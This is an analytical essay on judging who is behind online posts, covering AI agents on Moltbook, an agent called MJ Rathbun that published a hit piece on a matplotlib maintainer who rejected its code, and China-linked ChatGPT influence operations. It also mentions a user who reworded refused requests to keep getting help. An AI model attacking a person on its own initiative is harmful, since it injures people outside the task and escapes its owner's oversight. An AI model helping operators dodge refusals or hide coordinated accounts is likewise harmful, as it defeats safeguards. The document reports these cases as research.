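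AI companies have commercial reasons to present themselves as vigilant and to stress that their models gave operators little help. But these reports do contain unflattering details. Claude helped produce forged government documents in the Central African Republic, and when it refused requests in the Malaysian case, the user reworded them and carried on building.

AI companies have good reasons to withhold much of the evidence. Anthropic expects the person in Bangladesh to return with new accounts and has built ways to recognise them, which would be less useful if it explained exactly how they work. The People's Mojahedin had collected profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories, and publishing those records could endanger them. Releasing the false dossiers from Malaysia would spread the accusations in them. Companies also hold private conversations from users who turn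 out to be innocent.

These are reasons not to publish the prompts, but they do not prevent an independent check. Smith and colleagues propose that platforms let vetted investigators examine internal records inside a secure system, and this could work for AI companies too. The investigators could review the cases a company dismissed as well as those it published, and estimate how often it was wrong.

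## AI agents that post by themselves: the Moltbook studies of 2026

Unlike an AI company, the researchers who studied Moltbook in 2026 could not read the prompts behind a post. Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026 for AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions as well as words. Within days, agents were debating their own consciousness, founding a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. People around the world shared screenshots as evidence of what AI does when left alone.

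Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. The owner describes the agent's character in a file called SOUL.md. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals to check the site and decide whether to post. But the owner can also tell the agent to post immediately, and readers cannot tell these posts from the ones the agent decided to make.

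The security company Wiz found that anyone could access Moltbook's database, which held the keys needed to post as any agent. It also found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents. A striking post could therefore come from an agent acting on its timer, an agent following an order, or a person posting as an agent.

### Measuring how regularly an agent posts

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents from the people behind them by timing. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at regular intervals, and an owner who steps in should break the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

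coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

Two agents might each post five times, with an average gap of four hours. If the first agent's gaps are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours, their standard deviation is 0.07 hours and the coefficient of variation is about 0.02. If the second agent's gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 and 14.7 hours, the standard deviation is 6.2 hours and the coefficient is about 1.5. Li read values below 0.5 as autonomous scheduling and values above 1.0 as human intervention.

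The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Li left comments out of the calculation because agents can also reply whenever somebody mentions them. Only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts had enough gaps between posts to measure, so the results don't cover the other 82%.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous, very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
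| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous, regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human-influenced, irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced, very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li then tested whether timing was associated with two other signs of human involvement. These were the content of the posts (such as advertising, reports of a completed task, or exaggerated talk about being an AI) and the owner's X account, which might have no followers or an automatically generated name. Neither had a significant association with timing. Li concluded that the signals capture different aspects of human involvement, but the same result would appear if timing did not measure human involvement. Nobody had a list of posts that people had prompted, so the method's validation depended mainly on a shutdown of the site.

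### The shutdown as a test

After Wiz's discovery, Moltbook went offline on 31 January and reset every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation of the method, because agents with people actively running them would return first.

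The dates in this test are inconsistent. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown but dates it from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. A restart on 2 February would fit the 44 hours. It would also fit another team's data. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists nothing for 1 February but about 164,000 comments and replies for 2 February. If the site did restart that day, the period Li calls the "first six hours" began a day after the restart.

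The paper also gives opposite accounts of which agents came back first after the reset. Li names the agents that people were running in one passage and the agents on timers in another. The agents on timers supposedly needed no reconnection, although the reset applied to all agents. Li treats both accounts as support for the method.

The shutdown may have created the pattern that Li found. Li removed gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the hours when nobody could post. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour shutdown and ten times after it. It would have 18 gaps of four hours and one of 44, which gives a coefficient of variation of about 1.5, and the method would class it as human-influenced.

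The shutdown alone would make any agent that was active before and after it look more human. The share of agents classed as autonomous was 9.2% from 30 January to 2 February, then 47.9% from 3 to 6 February. Li did the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warned that errors might remain.

### Software that posts irregularly

Even apart from the shutdown, an agent can be irregular with no person behind it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 busiest agents still active in early March. By its measure, 99 were irregular, with coefficients above 0.7, but their median gaps were under four minutes. One agent had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These figures include comments, and the busiest agents are unusual, but they show that plainly automated accounts can be very irregular.

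Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, lists ordinary reasons for this. Another agent may mention the account and trigger a reply, the owner's laptop may be off, or the agent may check the site and decide not to post. The last reason alone can defeat the method. If an agent wakes on a perfect timer and posts at a random share q of its checks, its expected coefficient is

√(1 − q)

An agent that posts at half of its checks has a coefficient of about 0.71, and one that posts at a tenth of them has about 0.95. The coefficient falls below 0.5 only if an agent posts at more than three-quarters of its checks. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an agent, Sentinel, that would be unlikely to post this often because researchers told it not to post when it was uncertain whether a post was necessary, accurate and safe. Experiments in which researchers write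 the agents' instructions could supply the known cases that Li lacked.

Li also assumed that agents waited at least four hours between checks, but the instructions that Zerhoudi and colleagues quote set the interval at 30 minutes. The agents that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day. If they had checked only every four hours, they would have had to post several times per visit, which would have made the gaps between their posts uneven. Many of them were probably not on the schedule Li assumed.

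Very short gaps between comments are good evidence of automation, but they do not show that no person was directing the accounts. Four accounts, including EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, wrote 32% of the comments in Li's first ten days of data, nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li argued that one person ran all four. The timing strongly supports a common script, but the comments were more varied than usual, and Li acknowledged that several people might have been involved.

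### Who started the viral episodes

For each of six viral themes, Li searched for the earliest post containing related keywords, checked the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | First author's timing | Fall after the shutdown | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by people |
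| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by people |
| Promotion of cryptocurrencies | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by people |
| Hostility to humanity | Unclear (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably started by people |
| Stories about "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook's instructions |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

No theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, which Li presents as a central result. But only four of the agents that started themes had a usable timing score, and only 15.3% of all scored agents counted as autonomous. Four scored agents picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51).

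The falls in popularity are also hard to interpret. Although Li attributed "my human" stories to the site's own suggestions, they fell further than posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrencies. Fashions change within days on any new site, and more than 37,000 new agents joined during the later part of the study.

Li considered the first consciousness post, which linked error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, too sophisticated for an "untrained system", but any current language model could write it. The author appears to have been Dominus, an agent that Lewis studied. That same night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, so software was certainly posting from its account, but its owner might still have asked for the consciousness post.

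People did fake some of the viral content. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Li cites, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook. This is better evidence than the timing scores because it concerns particular posts, but it does not cover the thousands of other posts on the same themes.

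Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that nobody can determine whether an agent wrote any single post on its own, because its owner could have privately instructed it to produce the same text at the same time. The argument rules out certainty, but one explanation can still be more likely than the other. An owner could have dictated each of Dominus's 752 comments, for example, but few people would make that effort.

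They make an exception when an agent responds to unexpected news faster than a person could write an instruction, because the response was then more likely autonomous. But a fast response rules out only an instruction given after the news. An owner could have told the agent weeks earlier to blame every power cut on the government.

### Two studies that did not control for prompting

Two other large studies treated Moltbook as a society of agents. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents until the end of February and state that humans "can only observe passively". Li, Li and Zhou analysed 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February and also state that no human users take part. Neither study separated human-prompted posts from the rest, although *MoltNet* cites Li's paper.

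Two studies of Moltbook reached different conclusions about whether agents respond to approval. Feng and colleagues found that popular agents posted more after their most upvoted post, and that 71% of the agents they tested then wrote posts less similar to their own profiles. Li and colleagues compared each agent's next ten posts with its previous ten and found no movement towards the posts that had received the most votes. They got almost the same result after shuffling the votes at random.

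That comparison makes the second test more convincing. Agents in *MoltNet* were already drifting away from their profiles during their first week, so some of the change after a popular post would have happened anyway.

Human prompting could produce either result. An owner delighted by 500 upvotes may tell the agent to post more, which would make the agent appear to respond to the reward. An owner who orders the same advertisement every day would make the agent appear indifferent to its audience. The studies are useful descriptions of what accounts on Moltbook did, but they cannot establish what agents do without human direction.

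### Coordination that nobody ordered

On 9 February, agents published 356,389 posts in a fixed format that created units of a cryptocurrency-like token. These made up 96% of the day's posts in *MoltNet*. Li and colleagues, who saw an earlier stage of this activity, described it as spontaneous. But tokens appeal to owners, and thousands of owners may have told their agents to join in. That would make this a spontaneous crowd of people acting through software. Because owners had an average of 88 agents each, a fairly small number of people could also have produced many of the posts.

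Agents can also act alike because they read the same instructions. Moltbook's setup file tells each agent to fetch a checklist from the site's server and carry it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and traced three large shifts in activity to changes in those files. After Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, daily posts halved. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. Whoever writes such a file can synchronise thousands of accounts without asking them to post any particular message.

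Lewis describes a case that looks more like imitation. An agent called AI-Noon, which its owner had set up with material from Islamic tradition, described *isnad* as an early method of correcting errors. *Isnad* is the chain of narrators that scholars use to authenticate a saying of the Prophet. A more prominent agent, eudaemon_0, applied the idea to the security of the software that agents install. Other accounts used the word in 4,618 posts and comments, 69% of which named neither agent. One owner's choice of material probably started this, but nothing suggests that anyone directed the spread. A search for accounts that share rare words would still flag these accounts, as it flags human fans and activists.

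In experiments, researchers know what they told the agents. In *Generative Agents*, Park and colleagues (2023) put 25 agents in a simulated town and gave one of them the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agents coordinated the rest without a script, passing on invitations, and several turned up at the right time.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) came closer to showing coordination without a plan. Pairs of agents chose a name from a list and earned points if they matched. Each agent could remember only its own recent rounds, but whole groups settled on one name. The points gave agents a reason to match their partners, but nobody had told them to agree as a group. A small number of agents that kept using another name could then change the convention for everyone, which would be useful to an operator who controlled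 only a few accounts.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human contributor. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published about him, as Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In the post, it accused Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

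Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent's owner later contacted him anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The blogger Jonas reports that the SOUL.md file the owner disclosed gave the agent aggressive traits but no order to attack anyone. If this is accurate, the owner gave the agent those traits and the means to publish, but the agent chose the target and wrote the accusations.

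That account depends heavily on the agent's anonymous owner, who had good reason to deny ordering the attack. The owner also deleted the machines the agent ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The agent had switched between models from several companies, so no single company had seen everything it did. Together, those companies may still hold enough of the prompts to check the owner's story.

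A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a blog post about the case, argued that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt, and that the human was responsible anyway, as the user of a typewriter would be. The first point is correct, but the typewriter comparison is less apt because an agent can pick a victim while its owner is away.

An owner who did not order an attack still bears a good deal of responsibility for it, though ordering it would be worse. Someone who gives software a combative character, its own accounts and permission to publish, then leaves it unsupervised, can foresee that it may attack somebody. *When Agents Talk* (2026) similarly suggests that harmful posts on Moltbook may reflect how a person configured the agent rather than any intention of its own.

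Others may also be responsible. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists OpenClaw and Moltbook as the alleged developers. It names both the unknown owner and the agent, MJ Rathbun, as having deployed the system. Listing the agent records what happened, but an agent cannot pay damages or be made to answer questions. An investigator who finds an agent's owner has therefore not established who decided on a particular post.

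### Timing evidence on ordinary platforms

Li could assume that most Moltbook accounts had a timer, but that assumption doesn't hold on X or Facebook, where people have also long used software to schedule their own posts. A baker who writes seven posts on Sunday and schedules one for eight o'clock each morning has a coefficient of zero, even though a person wrote every word. If the baker schedules posts for 9:00, 13:00 and 18:00 each day, the gaps are 4, 5 and 15 hours and the coefficient is about 0.6, which Li would call unclear.

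A bot's owner can make its posts irregular with a line of code that adds random delays. Delays drawn from an exponential distribution, a standard choice, have a coefficient of variation of 1, and adding a nightly pause raises it further. An operator's AI-run personas would look irregular even without added delays if they mostly react to other people's posts. People on ordinary platforms also normally post at highly irregular intervals, because they post in bursts and then sleep.

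Extreme speed is more useful evidence. Lewis found two comments by eudaemon_0, of 704 and 763 characters, posted less than a thousandth of a second apart. Nobody could type and send those by hand that fast on any platform. The timing therefore shows that a program posted them, but a person could still have written them earlier.

Comparing timing across accounts probably carries over best to other platforms, because it does not depend on a heartbeat. If four accounts repeatedly comment on the same obscure posts within 12 seconds of each other, they are unlikely to be independent users, whether on X or on Moltbook. Breaking news can bring thousands of strangers to the same post at once, so the comparison works best on posts that few other people noticed.

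## Foreign accounts inside a genuine movement: the US data-centre dispute of 2026

An influence operation and a genuine movement can push the same message at the same time. This happened in the United States in 2026, in a dispute over the data centres that companies need to train and run AI. Residents objected to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and noise. Investors and politicians blamed China, and some Chinese accounts were indeed posting against data centres.

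### Accusations in May and June

In early May a local planning council in Utah approved the Stratos Project, a data-centre campus planned for about 40,000 acres. Kevin O'Leary, the Canadian investor and television personality behind it, said misinformation rose sharply after the approval. He claimed his staff had examined IP addresses and found "two cells" in Utah working for the Chinese government. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a political consultancy. Both organisations denied the claim, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story.

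IP addresses would be poor evidence for this claim, because outsiders normally can't see them and they don't show who is paying anyone. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. That revenue counts against years of funding in the millions, but the documents could not show money that arrived in 2026.

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". In mid-May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which advocates for cryptocurrency, alleged that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and Chinese-backed American leftists were working together against data centres. Its evidence about state media included stories on rising energy costs and opposition to data centres, but WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* pointed out that American outlets were also covering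 both topics heavily. Other accusations drew on the same thin evidence. O'Leary used a graphic from the institute's report in a video, and House Republicans cited the report in a letter to the FBI and the White House.

Industry groups also collected posts from abroad, some of which appear in Axios's *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. An account based in Africa described homes near a Meta data centre in Georgia that had lost water pressure, a story the *New York Times* had covered. A Facebook page called "Indiana Life", run from Bangladesh, had 44,000 followers and repeatedly posted that data centres would harm the state. The groups admitted they could not say precisely how many posts came from China or its proxies. None of the accounts in Axios's sample was based in China.

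Graphika had been following the debate on several platforms for a year. Its analyst Dina Sadek told WIRED that the Bangladeshi pages may exist only to make money. She had also seen a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned American technology companies. Apart from these, she had found no organised or large-scale foreign operation, and she concluded that Americans were leading the conversation. Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much."

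### OpenAI's evidence from ChatGPT

On 10 June, OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, both likely from China. Users in both clusters wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs.

| | "Data Center Bandwagon" | "Tech and Tariffs" |
|---|---|---|
| Main message to Americans | Data centres raise families' electricity bills | The US uses tariffs to dominate technology |
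| Further evidence | Work reports; requests to insult Chinese dissidents | Police terminology; a user who called his accounts a "water army" |
| Likely operator | A private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients | Unknown, but probably aligned with the Communist Party |

The data-centre users asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power plants compete for payments to be available in a later year, and whose cost ends up in household bills. Accounts that were likely fake then posted the comics on X beside links to real news stories. The users also had ChatGPT polish work reports about building believable personas, keeping backup accounts and stopping platforms from noticing that the accounts were coordinated, and they asked it for code to automate logins.

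The same users asked ChatGPT to write insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", and it refused. An American worried about electricity bills would have no reason to harass him, so these requests support a link to the Chinese state. OpenAI did not name the contractor or publish the evidence that identified it, and the contractor's client list does not show that a provincial government ordered the posts about data centres. One work report recommended using lifestyle and current-affairs content to establish new accounts, so the contractor may have chosen a topical American subject partly to make its personas look American.

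"Tech and Tariffs" had less to do with data centres. Its users told ChatGPT to draw President Trump but not Xi Jinping, and asked it to assess how the public would react to protests and police incidents. OpenAI thought their vocabulary was consistent with that of China's public security system but could not identify their institution.

OpenAI also linked the X accounts that posted this material to others that falsely claimed a leak of ChatGPT data had harmed them. It had to rely on the accounts' public behaviour, because none of those making the leak claims appeared to have posted text from its models. Some of these accounts had reposted a ChatGPT-written post about American intelligence agencies. Accounts from both groups had also quoted the same tweet by an unrelated user within a few hours.

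Unconnected accounts often quote the same popular tweet, so OpenAI checked every account that had quoted this one. All appeared to be fake. They were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. Genuine new users' accounts can look like this too, but it would be odd for only new users to quote a tweet. OpenAI judged that the two groups were likely part of one network.

One account had also posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that an earlier Chinese operation had shared. Anyone can copy an image from a public post, and OpenAI called this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

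Neither campaign gained much genuine engagement. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale and found no "meaningful breakout" for the data-centre posts. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already", as quoted in Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

OpenAI had found fake accounts, but it had published nothing to support the separate claim that China was paying American activists. People conflated the two claims anyway. On the day of the report, Senator Tom Cotton asked the acting attorney general to investigate Chinese influence on public opinion about data centres. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* presented the report as helping politicians who wanted to discredit the movement.

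### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy policy. X did not name the accounts or report how many people had seen their posts. DiResta asked what the rest had been doing, and whether the 200 belonged to a dedicated campaign or to a spam operation that posted about many subjects.

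Linvill found some of the posts, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Business Insider's reporting. X had published screenshots showing an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction". Linvill searched for it on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts and found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 accounts had received no engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

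A search for one hashtag would miss accounts that used only others, such as the two more that OpenAI had listed, "datacenters" and "datacentersuccess". The 59 accounts are fewer than a third of X's 200. Linvill's conclusion that "no real humans saw these posts" also goes slightly beyond his evidence, since people can read a post without liking or answering it, and X did not publish its view counts. Still, posts without a single like, reply or repost are unlikely to have influenced many people, while X's announcement had 3.2 million views within days.

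OpenAI had reported the "capacityauction" hashtag in June, along with similar cartoons. DiResta also thought that X had found some of the same network. OpenAI, X and Clemson were therefore probably describing one campaign, or parts of it, and counting them as three would overestimate the Chinese effort.

Graphika's later findings suggest more activity elsewhere. *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026) reports that by late August Graphika had identified 119 fake accounts on 10 platforms that posted AI-generated messages and images about AI, data centres and competition with China. Graphika linked them to Spamouflage, a long-running operation connected to the Chinese state. This is stronger evidence of an organised foreign effort than Sadek had in June, though the accounts averaged only about 12 per platform.

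Spamouflage has a poor record of persuading Americans. When Graphika reported in October that Spamouflage accounts were posing as US voters, Linvill called the network "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*). He thought it had been more effective at harassing Chinese people abroad.

X had linked only 200 of the accounts to the AI and energy debate, but some politicians described a much larger campaign. Chris Stewart, a former congressman who founded a nonprofit that promotes AI safeguards, told Deseret News (2026) that "it's not just 200; it's probably 200,000".

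### The opposition at home

Polls in 2026 found widespread opposition to data centres, though the pollsters asked about different things.

| Date and pollster | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May, Gallup | Construction of data centres in their community | 71% somewhat or strongly opposed |
| About June, Deseret News/Hinckley Institute | The Stratos Project (Utah voters only) | 60% opposed, 26% in favour |
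| Early August, University of Pennsylvania | New data centres in their area | 61% opposed |
| Late August, Economist/YouGov | Whether new data centres are good or bad for the country | 47% bad, 24% good |

The best evidence of a trend comes from the University of Pennsylvania, which found that opposition rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in August. The 71% figure from May came from a different pollster, so it is not evidence that opposition later fell. People can also think that data centres are good for the country without wanting one nearby. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* reports the 12-point rise and, despite its title, calls the domestic opposition "very real".

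Opponents also had effects that fake accounts alone could not produce. In Utah, anger over Stratos contributed to the June defeat of Stuart Adams, the state senate president. O'Leary agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size. Alliance for a Better Utah sued on behalf of five Box Elder County residents, who said that officials had not consulted them adequately.

Elsewhere, large numbers of people went to council meetings, and officials from both parties backed moratoriums on new data centres. In their letter, House Republicans cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed projects worth about $45.8 billion in Virginia alone. In Alabama, the Democratic candidate for governor, Doug Jones, proposed a one-year moratorium. His Republican opponent, Tommy Tuberville, blamed some of the opposition on Chinese propaganda (Alabama Daily News, 2026).

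### From foreign presence to foreign cause

The crowds at council meetings were real people, but fake accounts can influence real people. Proving that the accounts existed doesn't show that this happened. Operators look for disputes that are already popular, so Chinese accounts would probably turn up in a big American argument whether or not they affected it. Finding them is therefore very weak evidence that they caused the dispute.

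The dates are more informative. All the posts that Linvill found were from January, and their accounts were soon suspended. Opposition in the University of Pennsylvania's surveys then rose 12 points between February–March and August. The January posts could have had a delayed effect, but only on people who had seen them. No one can make the same comparison for the other accounts until X publishes the dates of their posts.

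The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so a 12-point rise is about 32 million people. For 200 accounts to have caused the whole rise, each would have had to persuade about 160,000 people. If all 200,000 accounts had campaigned against data centres, each would have had to persuade about 160. That is still implausible for accounts without followers, but the claim looks much less implausible when a politician quotes the larger number of accounts instead of the smaller one.

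To look for a smaller effect, researchers could compare people who saw the posts with similar people who did not:

estimated effect = change in opposition among exposed people − change among similar unexposed people

Suppose opposition rose from 49% to 63% among people who saw the foreign posts and from 49% to 61% among people who didn't. The estimated effect of the posts would be two points, and the other 12 would have happened anyway. The groups have to be similar because X tends to show posts against data centres to people who already dislike the centres, and their opinions might have hardened without any foreign posts. Only X knows who saw which posts. If hardly anyone saw the foreign ones, as Linvill's findings suggest, there may be too few exposed people to study.

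A small operation could still redirect a debate by introducing an argument that real people take up. A researcher could test this by finding the earliest uses of each argument and checking whether genuine accounts picked it up from the fake ones. The evidence so far suggests that this did not happen in the data-centre dispute. The Chinese accounts linked to local news reports about the capacity auction, so American journalists had covered the subject first. PJM, which ran the auction, manages the grid across much of the eastern United States but not in Utah, where opponents won one of their clearest victories.

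### Who benefits from blaming China

Some people who consider the Chinese effort serious do not deny that the opposition is real. The Republican congressman John Moolenaar, quoted in The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates*, said there were "legitimate questions about data centres" but that Beijing was exploiting them both openly and covertly. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, calls data centres "a ripe topic for foreign interference".

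In 2022 Spamouflage attacked the mining company Lynas over its planned rare-earths plant in Texas, then attacked two other companies after announcements about new production in North America. OpenAI saw a similar pattern in the later attacks on itself.

Investigators may also have missed much of the activity. Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* argues that an operation on X probably extends to other platforms, and the 119 accounts Graphika found support this. OpenAI also cannot see work done with local models. These are good reasons to keep looking, and DiResta agrees that platforms should remove even failed networks. But the possibility that more accounts exist is not evidence that they persuaded anyone.

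Some supporters of data centres went much further, including Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who wrote that "the negative sentiment started with China". Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA, by contrast, said corporations always point to "outside agitators" when they want to avoid legitimate criticism. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, said she knew the opposition was organic because people all over the country asked her for help. Her experience is good evidence that many opponents are sincere, but she could not know where every online post came from.

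DiResta compared the accusations to the way some people on the left had dismissed opponents as "Russian bots" after 2016. Even Stewart, who believed the Chinese campaign was large, warned developers not to tell a community that China had duped it. O'Leary had tried this, and the nonprofits he accused sued him.

OpenAI and X both have a stake in the dispute. OpenAI needs data centres, and its report called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". Elon Musk, who owns X, also has AI businesses that depend on data centres. DiResta wanted researchers without such interests to examine the accounts, as they had examined Twitter's takedowns before 2023.

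OpenAI's interest in the dispute is a reason to want an independent check of its attribution of the posts to a Chinese contractor. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the posts failed, since a company trying to discredit its opponents would gain more by reporting that the posts had worked. OpenAI also has a motive to play down the posts' reach, because ChatGPT wrote them. But Linvill, who does not share that motive, also found that they had almost no audience.

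## How often attributions have been wrong, 2017 to 2026

Journalists and researchers examined the claim that China was behind the opposition to data centres much more closely than they examine most attributions, and few people go back to check old ones. Most known errors come from cases where an accused person spoke up, a platform revised its data, or internal documents became public.

Someone making an attribution may mistake a real person for a bot, name the wrong country, or report that half of a discussion is fake when the true share is a tenth. These errors are hard to count together because the first concerns one account, the second often concerns a whole network, and the third concerns a percentage.

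### Hamilton 68

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched a website called Hamilton 68. It displayed the hashtags and topics popular among about 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance linked to Russian influence. The Alliance did not publish the list of accounts. Many journalists and politicians treated the site as a live measure of what Russian bots were promoting.

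In January 2018 the site showed heavy use of #ReleaseTheMemo, a hashtag calling for the release of a Republican memo about government surveillance. Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Adam Schiff, both Democrats, cited the Alliance's data when they asked Twitter and Facebook to investigate Russian involvement.

Twitter's staff had doubts and reconstructed the list from the requests that Hamilton 68 sent to Twitter's servers. They found 644 accounts, only 36 of which had registered in Russia. They concluded that the accounts were neither strongly Russian nor strongly bot-like, and that many belonged to ordinary conservatives in the United States, Canada and Britain. Twitter did not publish this review. It came out in January 2023, when the journalist Matt Taibbi released internal emails that Twitter's new owner had let him see.

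The Alliance replied that it had never described all the accounts as Russian. In its published method, it had described the list as a mix of accounts run by Russia and users who repeated Russian themes on their own initiative, some unknowingly. This is a fair defence of the wording, but nobody outside the Alliance could tell how many accounts were of each kind, so the site could not support the claim that Russia was pushing a particular hashtag. If most of the accounts belonged to American conservatives, a hashtag popular with conservatives would always rank high.

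Twitter's review also has limits, because where an account registered does not show who runs it, and Taibbi chose which emails to publish. Even so, the review is strong evidence against the common reading of Hamilton 68. In 2019 the Alliance replaced the site with one that tracks openly state-linked accounts, which anyone can check.

### Corrections by platforms

The clearest numerical correction also comes from Twitter. In October 2018 the company published data on 3,841 accounts that it attributed to the Internet Research Agency. In early 2019 it removed 228 of them (5.9%) because it had become more confident that a network in Venezuela had run them.

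Twitter still considered the 228 accounts deceptive, so they were not false positives. It had been wrong only about who was behind them, even though it had much better evidence than outsiders, including login records. Anyone who downloaded the collection in its first months would have studied Venezuelan tweets as examples of Russian propaganda.

In late 2017, Twitter gave Congress a list of 2,752 accounts that it linked to the agency. The technology site Motherboard found that one belonged to a real American with no apparent connection to Russia. He could show this because a congressional committee had published the list. People can't challenge an attribution this way if their accounts appear only in a platform's private records.

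A takedown can also harm genuine users even when the attribution is right. When Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts in July 2018, it also took down the event page for a protest in Washington against a white nationalist rally. A fake Page had created the event, but the administrators of five legitimate Pages were helping to host it, and more than 600 people had said they would attend. Local activists complained that Facebook had made their protest look like a Russian invention.

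In October 2018, shortly before the US midterm elections, Facebook removed 559 Pages and 251 accounts for spam and inauthentic behaviour. The people who ran some of the Pages, including The Free Thought Project, said they were real publishers with real audiences. Both sides could have been right, because a real publisher can use fake accounts to promote its articles. Without Facebook's records, outsiders can't tell whether these removals were correct.

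### Real people whom officials called bots

In April 2018, a month after the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, the British government briefed journalists on a rise in Russian disinformation. According to press reports, its analysis described two accounts, @Ian56789 and @Partisangirl, as bots. @Ian56789 had been posting about 100 times a day.

Both accounts belonged to real people. Sky News interviewed the British retiree behind Ian56789 the next day. Partisangirl was Maram Susli, a Syrian-Australian commentator who had often appeared on video. The interview and videos show that the accounts were not bots in the ordinary sense, though they can't prove that either person had no ties to a government.

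Early automated detectors made similar mistakes. The Oxford Internet Institute's rule of 50 tweets a day would have classed the retiree as automated. He also shared many of the Russian government's positions on Syria and Salisbury, which may have made the label seem more plausible. Anyone could have confirmed that he was a real person by messaging him.

### Percentages from commercial firms

Since then, companies that sell social media analysis have produced many of the figures that reach the public, often within days of a controversy. They did so when the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel introduced a plainer logo in August 2025. Conservatives accused the chain of abandoning its heritage, and it restored the old logo a week later.

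The analytics company PeakMetrics examined about 52,000 posts on X from the first 24 hours and classed 44.5% of them as coming from bots or likely bots. Among posts calling for a boycott, the share was 49%. Another company, Cyabra, reported that about a fifth of the accounts in the discussion were fake. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because PeakMetrics counted posts, Cyabra counted accounts, and the firms used different labels and samples. But headlines used them to claim that bots had driven the outrage, which neither percentage could establish.

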